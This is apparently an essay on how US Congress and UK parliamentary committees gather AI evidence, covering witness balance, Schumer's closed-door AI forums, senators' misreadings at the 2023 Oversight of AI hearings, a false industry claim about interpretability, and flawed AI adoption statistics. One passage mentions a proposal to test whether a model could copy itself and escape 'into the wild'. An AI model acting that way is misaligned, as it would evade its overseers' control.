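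In September a House Judiciary subcommittee returned to the question. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), a law firm's summary of that week in Congress, lists three Republican witnesses: Thierer, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas and David Bray of the Stimson Center, a think tank. All three argued for overriding state laws, the position of the party that had invited them. The minority's witness at a House Oversight hearing the same week, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, also sided with the party that had invited her, defending state regulation and warning against a ten-year moratorium.

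None of those four worked for a technology company. Anyone who sorted them by employer, as Leach and Ban and colleagues do, would record three think tanks and a university and miss the disagreement. A chair could easily look balanced while hearing only one opinion.

A friendly witness can still be useful. Thierer gave the Judiciary subcommittee several options, including a general moratorium and narrower bills that would override only state rules on frontier models or on algorithmic bias. Members who have decided to override state laws still have to choose which ones, and an expert who shares their aim may give better advice on that than an opponent would. But an undecided member learns little from the fact that each party found experts who agree with it.

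Commons committees don't divide witnesses between parties, so this pattern can't arise in quite the same way there. For the October 2026 session on AI security, one cross-party committee chose to hear both the former employees and the four developers. A committee's view of the subject can still shape whom it calls.

### Nine forums behind closed doors

Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums were the most ambitious attempt to do better. He and three other senators, two of them Republicans, hosted nine sessions between 13 September and 6 December 2023. In remarks quoted by VentureBeat, Schumer said he wanted "the best of the best" to talk to one another while senators and staff "just listen".

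Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, puts the total number of guests at 165, which is consistent with the press count of 22 people at the first forum. The Senate AI Working Group, which hosted the session, lists 31 because nine organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, appear twice on its list.

Critics had a point about the first guest list. About 60% of the guests came from well-known technology companies, according to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*. Later lists were more mixed. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly forty from civil society and fourteen from academia. The first forum had 22 guests, about 13 of them from industry, so industry supplied roughly 31 of the 86 guests at the next five, or 36%. The last forum, on national security, was again weighted towards industry, with two civil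 liberties groups and one union among many technology and defence companies.

The number of senators attending varied widely between forums. More than 65 went to the first, which featured famous executives, and VentureBeat reported about 20 at the second. The eighth, on catastrophic risks, drew six senators, including the four hosts, or roughly a tenth as many as the first. Its guests were people who study whether frontier AI could cause a disaster, including Bengio, Russell, OpenAI's head of preparedness and Anthropic's chief science officer.

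The argument for holding the forums behind closed doors was that people would speak more freely and politicians would behave better. Mike Capps, who ran the AI company Howso and spoke at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that nobody was trying to create a partisan moment for television. He saw about 80 congressional staff intently taking notes and was surprised by how well informed the senators were. Senator Cynthia Lummis said she had half expected the first session to be "a nothingburger" but had learned a lot.

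Elizabeth Warren objected to the exclusion of the press and to the rules, complaining that senators at the first forum sat and asked no questions, as Fortune (2023) reports. Josh Hawley thought it was wrong to treat "the biggest monopolists in the world" as a source of wisdom on how to regulate them. Schumer replied that a highly technical subject needed experts. The hosts published many of the guests' written statements, but the conversations, which were meant to be the point of the forums, are known only from summaries and from what guests told reporters.

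Those accounts include a few examples of guests correcting each other. At the fifth forum, Yaël Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League raised reports that Adobe had been selling AI-generated images of the Israel-Gaza conflict, with an Adobe director in the room. When the chief executive of the facial recognition company Clearview AI described helping Ukraine and tracking down child abusers, a labour leader answered that such tools had also been used to surveil workers and unmask protesters. A union president challenged technology companies that wanted the government to make "big bets" on AI. In each case, the correction came from outside the industry. Supporters of developer-led panels hope that rival companies will police one another. Miller's reporting includes no comparable example of that, although companies may have been less willing to tell her about their quarrels.

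The eighth forum, held in private, offers some evidence on whether privacy makes people candid. Schumer opened by asking all seventeen guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that human-level AI ends in catastrophe, and gave each of them thirty seconds or less to answer. Russell refused to treat it as a forecasting question because people will decide what happens. He told Miller that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. If he is right, meeting in private did little to weaken the link between guests' financial interests and their stated views. That link may also exist because people who think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it. Without a transcript, nobody outside the room can check who gave which answer.

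Time was also short. The fourth forum had sixteen guests and lasted two hours, which left seven and a half minutes each if nobody else spoke. Several guests said Clearview's chief executive got a notable amount of that time. A specialist in racial equity had no chance to rejoin the discussion on lending algorithms. A five-minute limit is crude, but it stops one confident guest from using up other guests' time.

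### What came out of the forums

In May 2024 the four hosts published a 31-page roadmap for Senate committees. They called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI innovation, a federal data privacy law, and enforcement of existing consumer protection and civil rights laws against AI systems. They also asked committees to define human-level AI better and to estimate its likelihood and dangers (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*).

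Business was pleased with the roadmap, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said that many of the recommendations matched positions it had long championed. Tech Policy Press reported that civil society groups' reactions were almost uniformly negative, and some of the critics had been guests at the forums. EPIC (2024), a privacy organisation, joined 52 other organisations and advocates in a "shadow report" arguing against the roadmap. According to Axios (2024), they warned that a process beginning with "industry in the driver's seat" will fail the public interest.

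The spending target is the best evidence for that charge. Roll Call (2024) notes that it came from a national security commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. Schmidt attended two of the forums, and the head of a think tank he chairs was at the second, where the hosts say every guest endorsed the commission's figures. But the guests at that forum also included the president of the NAACP (a civil rights organisation) and the director of the AFL-CIO's technology institute. They may have just accepted the commission's figures, or thought public research money was a good idea.

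Schumer had also decided much of his position beforehand. He had named his plan the SAFE Innovation Framework in June 2023, three months before the first guest arrived. His roadmap put innovation first, as one would expect whether or not the guests persuaded him.

I think the hosts' search for consensus explains the roadmap better than the guest list does. People who agree on little else can often agree to spend money. At the eighth forum, the guests differed widely on how dangerous AI might become but mostly agreed that it needed more research, and the roadmap mostly offers further study on that subject. When a process seeks consensus, a few guests who deny that a risk exists can block a firm recommendation however many others are worried, and inviting more critics would not have changed that.

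Public witness lists also miss what companies say to senators outside hearings. In a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren said that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, had declined to testify at a public hearing on AI on 11 June 2026 but had found time for a private dinner with Republican senators. Huang had been a guest at the first forum. Testifying is probably one of the less useful ways for someone with that access to influence a senator.

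### What only developers can tell a committee

The strongest objection to counting witnesses is that they aren't interchangeable. If OpenAI has a model that nobody outside the company has used, replacing its witness with a law professor makes the panel more balanced but leaves members knowing less about the model. Committees seem to accept this, since they invite corporations relatively more often when exploring a subject than when weighing a bill.

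I think the objection is right, but it supports inviting particular people more than inviting companies in general. The chief executive of a large developer knows its plans and public positions, but a question about how a model behaved in a test for dangerous abilities should go to whoever ran the test. The forums included two people with that sort of expertise, from OpenAI and Anthropic, but hardly any senators attended.

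A developer's private knowledge also does not extend to every question on the agenda. Altman knew better than anyone else at the first hearing what OpenAI's current systems could do, and he told senators that the systems could not yet cure cancer or solve climate change. He had no similar advantage in predicting whether future systems could, or in judging whether the government should license them. A chair could reasonably let developers speak first about their own models and give them no special standing on other questions.

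### How to find out whether composition matters

Researchers have mostly counted witnesses because that is easy. To find out whether the choice of witnesses matters, they would have to measure what members or their staff believe before and after hearing a panel, and vary the panel independently of the chair's existing views.

In the simplest design, researchers would randomly assign congressional staff to watch one of two recorded panels on the same subject, one made up of developers and the other a mix of developers and critics, and question them again a month later. The questions should include facts with known answers, such as what a company has promised to test before it releases a model, because a change in support for regulation could mean that staff had learned something or merely that the witnesses had charmed them. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in correct answers with reasonable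 confidence would take about 385 people in each group. The two groups together would need more people than Congress has members, so staff or state legislators would have to stand in for them.

Real hearings could also provide evidence. If a witness falls ill the day before, the panel is left unbalanced for a reason the chair did not choose, and with enough such cases researchers could compare what members said and did afterwards. An easier check is to date every appearance of an idea, as with Booker and the genie. If senators were already using an argument before any witness made it, the hearing was not its source.

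I would most like to know whether staff who watched only developers testify got more of the technical facts right but also overrated the companies' safeguards. If so, Schmidt and his critics would both be partly right, and a committee would do best to question developers closely about their models and ask someone else how far to trust the answers. If the two groups gave much the same answers on everything, the long argument over which witnesses to invite would look like a poor use of a committee's time.

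## Documented misunderstandings in hearings and written evidence

Members can misunderstand even well-chosen witnesses. The Senate's first "Oversight of AI" hearing, on 16 May 2023, put a leading developer, an established technology company and a well-known critic on one panel, all under oath. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows senators misreading witnesses, dropping the conditions witnesses attached to their answers and leaving an incomplete statement unchallenged. Similar errors appear in the second hearing of the series and in written evidence to the House of Lords. Spotting most of these errors required no technical knowledge.

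### From human survival to jobs

Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI's description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then told him, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman's statement was about human survival. Blumenthal had said in his opening remarks that mass unemployment was perhaps his own biggest nightmare, and he seems to have read that fear into Altman's words.

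Blumenthal then asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about employment for roughly 300 words. He said that GPT-4 was good at tasks rather than jobs, that it would fully automate some jobs, and that he was optimistic about the jobs of the future. He did not correct Blumenthal or name a nightmare. Christina Montgomery of IBM also talked about jobs in her answer.

After giving his own views on employment, Gary Marcus, the critic on the panel, said that "Sam's worst fear I do not think is employment", and that Altman had never said what it was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways, but he did not describe any. Blumenthal thanked him, and the next senator changed the subject to Altman's upbringing in Missouri.

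Altman was more specific later in the hearing, when John Kennedy asked a more specific question. Kennedy told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and asked what rules they would write. Altman proposed, among other things, testing before deployment whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". Blumenthal's misreading doesn't seem to have lasted. Leach quotes him during the same series of hearings as thinking that superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away".

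A smaller misunderstanding concerned CERN, the European physics laboratory. Marcus had suggested that the world might need something like it, but focused on AI safety. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, called CERN "the international arbiter of nuclear research, I suppose", and admitted he wasn't sure that was fair. CERN runs experiments and has no authority over anyone else's, but Marcus did not correct him. Altman then brought up the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does inspect other people's facilities. Chris Coons later described the model under discussion as "CERN and nuclear energy", although a shared laboratory and an inspectorate would need quite different laws.

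### Conditions that fell away

In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government might license models "above a threshold of capabilities". Lindsey Graham later asked him whether "these tools you're creating should be licensed". Altman said yes and got as far as "We think any" before Graham interrupted: "Okay. That's the simplest way." At that point, a listener could reasonably have believed that OpenAI wanted the government to license GPT-4.

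Altman did not explain that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" until Mazie Hirono wondered how a scheme could cover such a vast field. He had in mind much more powerful systems, which he said might take a long time to arrive. Graham had understood the company to be volunteering for regulation now, not at the unknown date Altman described to Hirono. Durbin had already called it historic that companies should "plead with us to regulate them".

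Marsha Blackburn credited Altman with a promise he may not have made. She said she was glad that OpenAI's models would not be "trained using consumer data", and asked him to make the same commitment for songwriters' work. He did not dispute this. When she returned to privacy, he said people should be able to say "I don't want my personal data trained on". That describes an opt-out, which is weaker than a promise not to train on consumer data, and her time ran out before either of them mentioned the difference.

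Leach describes a case that spans two hearings. In May, Altman said OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but added that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". In July, Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses", together with screening X-rays. He left out the caveat and did not distinguish X-ray screening, which software could already do, from the other two uses, which it could not.

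Leach's explanation is that senators drop the uncertainty in industry testimony. The May transcript makes that less convincing here, because Blumenthal mentioned curing cancer as one of AI's "promises" in his opening statement, before Altman spoke. By July he was wording the same hope more confidently. Leach's other example has the same problem. Durbin's remark that drug companies "could" use AI to find new treatments also came before any witness had spoken, and it still expresses uncertainty.

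Dropping the conditions attached to a claim does the most harm when members weigh a safety rule against its drawbacks. A senator who thinks AI is already curing cancer will expect a six-month delay to cause deaths this year, while one who thinks AI might cure cancer in a decade will ask whether a delay now would make any difference by then.

### A $14 quadrillion estimate

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, told the July hearing that success in building general AI (AI that can do the full range of human mental work) would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach notes in a footnote that he didn't say how he arrived at this figure. She adds that it is about 222 times the value of the whole US stock market, which was about $62.8 trillion in July 2025.

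The usual way to value a future stream of income is to discount it, so that a dollar next year counts for slightly less than a dollar today. If AI added the same amount, F, to the world's income every year forever, and the discount rate were r, the stream would be worth F/r now. For the stream to be worth $14 quadrillion at a rate of 5%, AI would have to add $700 trillion a year. The world now produces something over $100 trillion a year, so this would be like adding six or seven more world economies. At 3%, AI would have to add $420 trillion a year.

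This also assumes that the money starts arriving immediately. If it started twenty years from now, the same stream would be worth about $5.3 quadrillion today at the 5% rate. Russell's figure assumes success, so calculating an expected value means multiplying it by the chance of success and subtracting whatever failure would cost.

None of this makes the figure absurd, but how legislators use it matters a lot. Russell had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. Taken at face value and discounted at 5%, his estimate implies that delaying the benefits by six months would cost about $340 trillion, or around three years of world output. Hardly any safety rule could justify that cost. Yet the same estimate also makes failure enormously expensive, so the pause would pay for itself if it raised the chance of success by two and a half percentage points.

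Russell called the prize "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward", which suggests he was explaining why companies find it so hard to stop. Leach instead presents the number as an attempt to quantify the benefits of AI. A senator could have found out which Russell meant, and what he had assumed, by asking how he calculated the number.

Senators also introduce untested findings. At the May hearing, Josh Hawley described a paper, posted about a month earlier, in which researchers from MIT and Google used language models to predict how people would answer opinion surveys. He said it did so "with remarkable accuracy" and asked whether organisations could use such predictions to change how people vote, which is very different from predicting their answers. Altman agreed that manipulation worried him, and Marcus said the real risk was worse, citing a second study that he noted had not yet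 been peer reviewed. Neither witness asked how accurate the predictions had been or whether anyone had used them to influence a voter.

### The black box problem, "resolved"

The clearest false statement about the technology comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, in its written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models. Critics often call AI models black boxes because nobody can fully explain why a model gives the answer it does. The firm told the committee that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue".

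They had not. A model of this kind contains billions of numbers adjusted during training, and researchers had explained only small parts of what those numbers do. About six months before the firm made its claim, Marcus had told the Senate that even the makers of these systems "don't entirely understand how they work", and Altman, on the same panel, did not disagree.

The claim mattered because the firm was arguing for open models. Andreessen Horowitz's *Written evidence on Large Language Models* warns that "overbearing regulations risk ceding western leadership to China" and says open models give academics an "unbounded laboratory". The point about academics is reasonable, since researchers can't study a model's internal workings without access to them. But people can have access to a model's numbers without understanding them. If the black box problem were solved, a regulator could inspect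 an open model and certify that it was safe. Since it isn't, the regulator would still have to test how the model behaves, and could miss something.

The firm used the same passage in a letter to President Biden. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the programmer John Carmack. When people challenged the passage, Carmack said he had not proofread the letter. He and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, conceded that the claim was false. Their admission is better evidence than any rebuttal from a rival, because they had no reason to make it unless the claim was false.

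Carelessness is at least as likely an explanation as deceit, since a firm that pastes the same paragraphs into letters to two governments can repeat an error in both. The evidence to the Lords contains another sign of reused text. Its section on national security opens with the claim that "America's AI leadership is crucial", although the evidence was addressed to a British committee.

The Lords inquiry heard from witnesses who could have judged the sentence. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's transcript, one session included a professor of safety-critical systems, the managing director of Mozilla.ai and the head of a company that audits AI. But a committee questions witnesses mainly about their own evidence, and it can't ask about a doubtful line in another submission until someone notices it. A technically trained member of staff would have been more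 likely to catch this error than any of the others here.

### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

After hearing the witnesses' proposals for regulation, Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. "No," Altman said. "I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy replied, "Really?" and told him he needed a lawyer or an agent.

Gruber (2026) recounts that in December 2023 Marcus published an article calling this answer "only half the truth". Altman held a stake in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, and Y Combinator held a stake in OpenAI. Marcus thought that this indirect interest might be worth tens of millions of dollars and that Altman should have disclosed it.

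Altman confirmed the indirect interest in court on 12 May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer used the Senate answer to attack Altman's truthfulness. Altman's lawyers complained in a filing of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" in the cross-examination, according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*. However, the allegation about his Senate answer rested on a fact that Altman had just admitted.

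How much the omission matters depends partly on the size of the stake, which is not public. Gruber reports, on the word of one unnamed source, that Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of OpenAI. That would be worth about $5.1 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, so each 1% of Y Combinator's holding that belonged to Altman would be worth about $51 million. Dina (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* that in October 2026 Altman called his interest a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure". Even a very small share of OpenAI can be worth a great deal of money, although Altman was already rich without it.

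Altman's 2023 answer was accurate about shares in his own name but incomplete about his finances. Kennedy had asked about money in general, and the exchange left the impression that Altman had nothing to gain. Blumenthal had already given a clue to Altman's indirect interest by introducing him as a former president of Y Combinator. However, a lawyer preparing a cross-examination would be more likely to ask about indirect interests than a senator who had just been pleasantly surprised by an answer.

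Even that question would have been too narrow. Musk's lawyer also asked about deals between OpenAI and other companies in which Altman had invested, and Altman replied that he had disclosed his conflicts and stepped back from decisions where appropriate. His lack of direct equity was not a permanent arrangement either. Fortune (2024) reports that in September 2024 OpenAI's board said it had discussed whether to give him some, and that Altman and his finance chief told staff that investors were concerned he had none. He still had no direct stake in October 2026, but by then he had told an interviewer that refusing one had been a mistake and had turned out to be a "big trust-destroying thing".

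### Errors and forecasts

Andreessen Horowitz's statement was false when the peers received it, whereas Altman's remark about cancer and climate change was a forecast, and he labelled it as one. Critics of AI hype often treat the two alike. Leach objected in March 2026 that industry claims about benefits involve "currently unrealized possibilities", which was a fair description of Altman's examples. She also made the technical claim that "AI models copy" instead of learning or understanding.

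That claim has not held up well. In his May 2023 opening, Blumenthal had listed new understandings of physics among AI's promises. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports on the proof in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem; the other half, the "mass gap", was still open late that month. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, writing for the committee in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it built on. An AI can rely heavily on earlier work and still prove something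 new, as human mathematicians do.

A committee that dismissed all talk of discovery as marketing in 2023 would have been wrong about mathematics, though cancer and climate change remain unsolved. It would also have been a mistake to treat such talk as a description of existing products, which had achieved nothing on the list. The sensible course was to record the forecast with its date and check it later.

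Critics' forecasts should be checked in the same way. Marcus told the May hearing that in twenty years people would laugh at the AI of 2023 because it "couldn't really do planning" and its reasoning was limited. AI improved much faster than that, and by September 2025, when Samuel Hammond testified to the House, GPT-5 could manage tasks that took a person more than two hours. Marcus also guessed that general AI might be fifty years away. It is too early to call that guess wrong, but his first forecast gives some reason to doubt it.

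Statements of intention are harder to check. Altman told the same hearing that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* later noted that confirmation of GPT-5 came on 13 November 2023, three days before the six months ended. One of them pointed out that having no plans to do something is different from planning not to do it. The date of a public confirmation doesn't show when training began, so it doesn't prove that Altman misled anyone. But a senator who took his statement as a promise to wait six months would have misunderstood it.

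### Did senators lack knowledge or a reason to ask again?

Members could probably have caught most of these errors without technical knowledge. They did need to know something about neural networks to doubt that the black box problem was solved. But they didn't need computer science to see that a threat to human existence isn't mainly about unemployment, to ask where a number came from, or to wonder whether a former investor still has an investment.

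Senators at the May hearing also got more specific answers by pressing witnesses. Graham asked Altman whether AI could let a drone choose its own target. Altman, who had just said that military questions were far outside his expertise, replied that "we shouldn't allow that". Graham said, "Well, can it be done?" and Altman said, "Sure." When Montgomery called for transparency and governance, Kennedy asked what she meant by transparency, who would do the governing, and under which rules. Kennedy had opened by supposing that many members of Congress do not understand AI, but he got more detail from the panel than most of his colleagues did.

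Senators had some reason not to press Altman. When he finally gave his vague answer about harm to the world, Blumenthal said he hoped the rest of the industry would follow Altman's and IBM's example and testify, and noted that both had also met senators privately. A chair who wants more chief executives to testify has a motive to be gracious to the first one. But the senators who did press Altman risked little, which suggests the motive was fairly weak.

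If incentives were the main cause, errors should mostly favour the industry, as the five main cases do. They make AI sound safer, more useful or better understood than it was, or make Altman seem less interested in the money. But Leach was looking for industry influence, and anyone who does that will find errors of that kind first. The transcript also has errors that made AI sound more dangerous, such as Hawley's leap from predicting surveys to steering elections. Blackburn likewise pressed Altman about a music generator called Jukebox as though it were a product like ChatGPT, until he explained that it was a research release that hardly anyone used. One would expect errors in both directions from busy people working with unfamiliar material.

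Time limits explain much of the rest. Each senator had seven minutes, which several divided among three witnesses. Graham gave Altman one minute on AI and warfare. To get an answer to his question, Coons had to interrupt a long account of why OpenAI releases its models. A senator who asks a follow-up has to give up the next item on his list, whether or not he understands the technology.

Lack of knowledge explains the Lords case and some of the loose talk about what AI could do. Most of the other misunderstandings arose because nobody asked a follow-up question, and teaching members more about AI would do little to prevent those. Giving one person the job of noticing gaps and asking about them, with time set aside for it, would probably help more.

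### Correcting the record

The fastest correction in any of these cases came from another witness. Marcus corrected Blumenthal's misreading within minutes, but he had to volunteer the correction and said he didn't know whether he was allowed to. A chair could end each panel by asking the witnesses whether they thought anything said was wrong. This would take five minutes and suit panels of rivals especially well. It would not have helped in the case of Altman's finances, because Marcus only learned about them afterwards.

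Committees usually follow up on what a hearing misses with written questions for the record. The Senate Judiciary Committee's volume lists questions to Altman from Durbin, Blumenthal, Kennedy and Thom Tillis, and his replies to all four. Such questions work best when a senator already suspects a problem. They normally go out soon after the hearing, but Marcus's article about Y Combinator appeared seven months later. The printed transcript, dated 2024, gives Altman's answer about equity as he spoke it, without a note.

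Three years later, a private lawsuit forced Altman to explain that answer under cross-examination. *Memes on his phone! Sam Altman's trial testimony takes a turn* (2026), a report on the trial, mentions that Republicans on the House Oversight Committee had by then opened an inquiry into his financial dealings. That committee is in a different chamber from the one that heard the original answer.

In Westminster, the word "corrected" can mislead. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its session with the safety professor as a "corrected transcript". The label means that the transcript is a reliable record of what people said, not that anyone has checked whether it was true. Publishing written evidence likewise shows only that the committee accepted the submission.

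The length of the record makes later checking even harder. Blumenthal added ten documents to the record of the May hearing. One of them, a report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, runs from page 190 to page 1,455 of the printed volume, while the hearing itself takes up fewer than sixty pages. A false sentence in that report could stay there indefinitely, and an advocate could later cite it as evidence submitted to the Senate.

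Committees could address the worst of these misunderstandings with little effort. Before relying on a factual claim in a report, staff could ask the witness for its source and ask one other witness who has reason to disagree to comment on it. They could publish both replies next to the original evidence. Checking a single sentence this way would have shown the peers that the black box problem was still open. A clerk could have spent about ten minutes writing to Altman to ask him to list every direct and indirect interest in OpenAI.

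## What industry surveys and company questionnaires can show

A committee could send its own questions, for example by writing to Sam Altman to ask for a list of his investments, but committees more often rely on surveys that somebody else designed and ran. A trade body quotes a survey in its written evidence, a witness repeats the percentage, and staff put it in the opening paragraph of a report. Most percentages about AI use rest on self-reports, meaning unchecked information that organisations give about themselves, although they look more solid than testimony.

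### Two surveys of AI use

In July 2024 the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries for *The state of AI*, and 78% said their organisation used AI in at least one business function. The US Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses every two weeks, had a rate of about 5.7% in September 2024. McKinsey's figure was nearly fourteen times as high. The Census figure is calculated from Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, which reports that the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025 (3.9 ÷ 0.68 = 5.7).

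Honest answers could produce that gap. The Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used a chatbot to write its adverts could correctly answer no. The same firm could answer yes to McKinsey, because marketing is a business function.

In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question to cover AI use "in any of its business functions". The measured rate of AI use rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Among manufacturers it rose by 7.5 points, from under 5% to about 12%, presumably because many factories use AI in the office rather than on the production line. Anyone who compared September with December without noticing the new wording could mistake its effect for a large increase in businesses' use of AI.

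Wording explains only part of the gap with McKinsey. A similar change in 2024 would have raised the Census figure from 5.7% to around 10%, still far below 78%. The main European survey goes further than the new American question. It names eight technologies, such as speech recognition, and asks firms whether they use any of them for any purpose. In Europe, this produces a rate five times as high as asking about production alone. The St. Louis Fed's economists applied that ratio to American firms in early 2025 and predicted 34%, twice what the Census Bureau found when it broadened its question. They suspect that firms asked a single general question overlook uses that a list would bring to mind.

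### Counting firms or counting workers

Most of the remaining difference comes from who answers. Most American firms are tiny, but most Americans work for large ones. The table uses the real distribution of firms and jobs from Allen's note, but the figures in the last column are invented to show what happens when large firms use AI more.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI (assumed) |
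|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 15% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 60% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 90% |

The share of firms in this economy that use AI is 17% if every firm counts once and 63% if each counts in proportion to its workforce, even though both figures cover the same businesses on the same day.

McKinsey did not weight its replies by workforce, but its sample leaned heavily towards the bottom row because 42% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It counted people rather than firms and weighted them by their country's share of world GDP.

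The choice of measure mattered just as much at the end of 2025. Allen's note gives five figures for American AI use in November and December. About 12% of workers had used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) every day in the previous week, and 41% used it for work at all. Some 18% of firms used AI of any kind. About 54% of the workforce was at firms that used large language models, and 78% at firms that used some form of AI. The 78% figure comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior executives and matches McKinsey's only by coincidence. A witness could honestly quote any of the five, and would probably choose the one that supported their argument.

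Careful critics of the industry also misreport survey results. Leach, who faults senators for dropping the caveats from company testimony, writes that around 78% of American businesses currently use AI and attributes the figure to McKinsey. But McKinsey surveyed people in 101 countries, in July 2024.

A committee can avoid most of this trouble by deciding what it wants to know before it looks for a number. If it is considering a rule for every business that uses AI, it needs a count of firms. If it is worried about AI monitoring employees, it needs a count of workers, and 18% would badly understate how many people could be affected.

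### Firms that don't reply

Even the Census Bureau, which contacts about 200,000 businesses in each survey round, hears back from few of them. In late 2025 around 20,000 replied, or 10%, down from about 16% around the start of 2024. Response rates this low can lead to nonresponse bias, the error that arises when the firms that answer differ from the ones that don't.

The error from firms that don't reply depends on how they would have answered, which nobody knows. Suppose a share r of firms reply, a share a of those use AI, and a share b of the silent ones do. The true rate is ra + (1 − r)b. With r at 10% and a at 18%, the true rate would be 10.8% if a tenth of the silent firms used AI, and 28.8% if three-tenths did. The random error in a sample of 20,000 is only about half a percentage point. Collecting another 20,000 replies from the same sort of firm would reduce only the random error.

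Statisticians can reduce the bias caused by firms not replying by giving extra weight to replies from the kinds of firm that reply least. This works if small builders who ignore the survey resemble those who answer it. That assumption is fairly safe for a compulsory tax return but less safe for a voluntary survey about AI, because people who like AI may be more willing to respond.

### The Treasury Committee's 75%

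The Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) drew on a survey of financial firms by the industry's regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), published in November 2024, fourteen months before the committee's report, found that 75% of responding firms were using AI.

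A regulator is a better source than a consultancy, since firms have some reason to be careful about what they tell it. But the 75% is a share of the 118 firms that replied. Of the 19 insurers, 95% used AI, as did 94% of the 18 international banks. This implies that only about two-thirds of the other 81 firms used it. If twice as many insurers and international banks had replied and answered in the same way, the overall figure would have been 80% without any firm changing its use of AI.

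The definition was also broad, covering any machine that simulates human intelligence, including systems that learn or solve problems. The most common technique, at 32% of reported uses, was gradient boosting, which combines many simple decision rules and can help banks predict things like fraud. Transformers, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, made up 10%. Firms rated 62% of their uses as having low importance to the business. The 75% figure is therefore decent evidence that financial firms use AI in a broad sense, but poor evidence of how much they depend on frontier AI.

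The figure was probably also out of date by the time the committee reported. The regulators' next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out that October. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports the new total of 86%, a rise of eleven points. With samples of around 100 firms, the true rise could easily be anywhere from one point to twenty-one, even if the regulators had picked the firms at random.

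The two surveys don't show a trend in AI autonomy because they measure different things. In 2024, 2% of AI *uses* involved fully autonomous decisions. In 2026, 2% of *firms* gave a high degree of autonomy to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. By then 80% of firms had deployed agents, and a bank that grants real autonomy to one agent might have a hundred others that wait for approval. An MP could mistake the matching percentages for evidence that nothing had changed.

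### From 0.4 percentage points to £400 billion

Some figures that look like survey results are estimates. The November 2026 report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opens with one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth over the next decade. The committee says this is equivalent to "up to £38 billion" in extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

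This forecast comes from an economic model, not from a survey of what British firms had gained from AI. Such a model depends on assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI and how much time it will save them, so the disagreement between 6% and 78% can affect the forecast.

The committee says it used current UK GDP, which works out from its own figures at about £2.92 trillion (£38 billion ÷ 1.3%). Both ends of the range are simple to calculate from that figure.

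| Extra growth a year | Extra output in year one | Extra output in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | £2.92tn × 0.004 = £12bn | £2.92tn × (1.004¹⁰ − 1) = £119bn |
| 1.3 points | £2.92tn × 0.013 = £38bn | £2.92tn × (1.013¹⁰ − 1) = £403bn |

The committee gave the whole range in percentage points but converted only the top of it into pounds, writing "up to £400 billion". Few readers will calculate the bottom figure, £119 billion, which is less than a third as large. The committee could have given both figures in about the same space.

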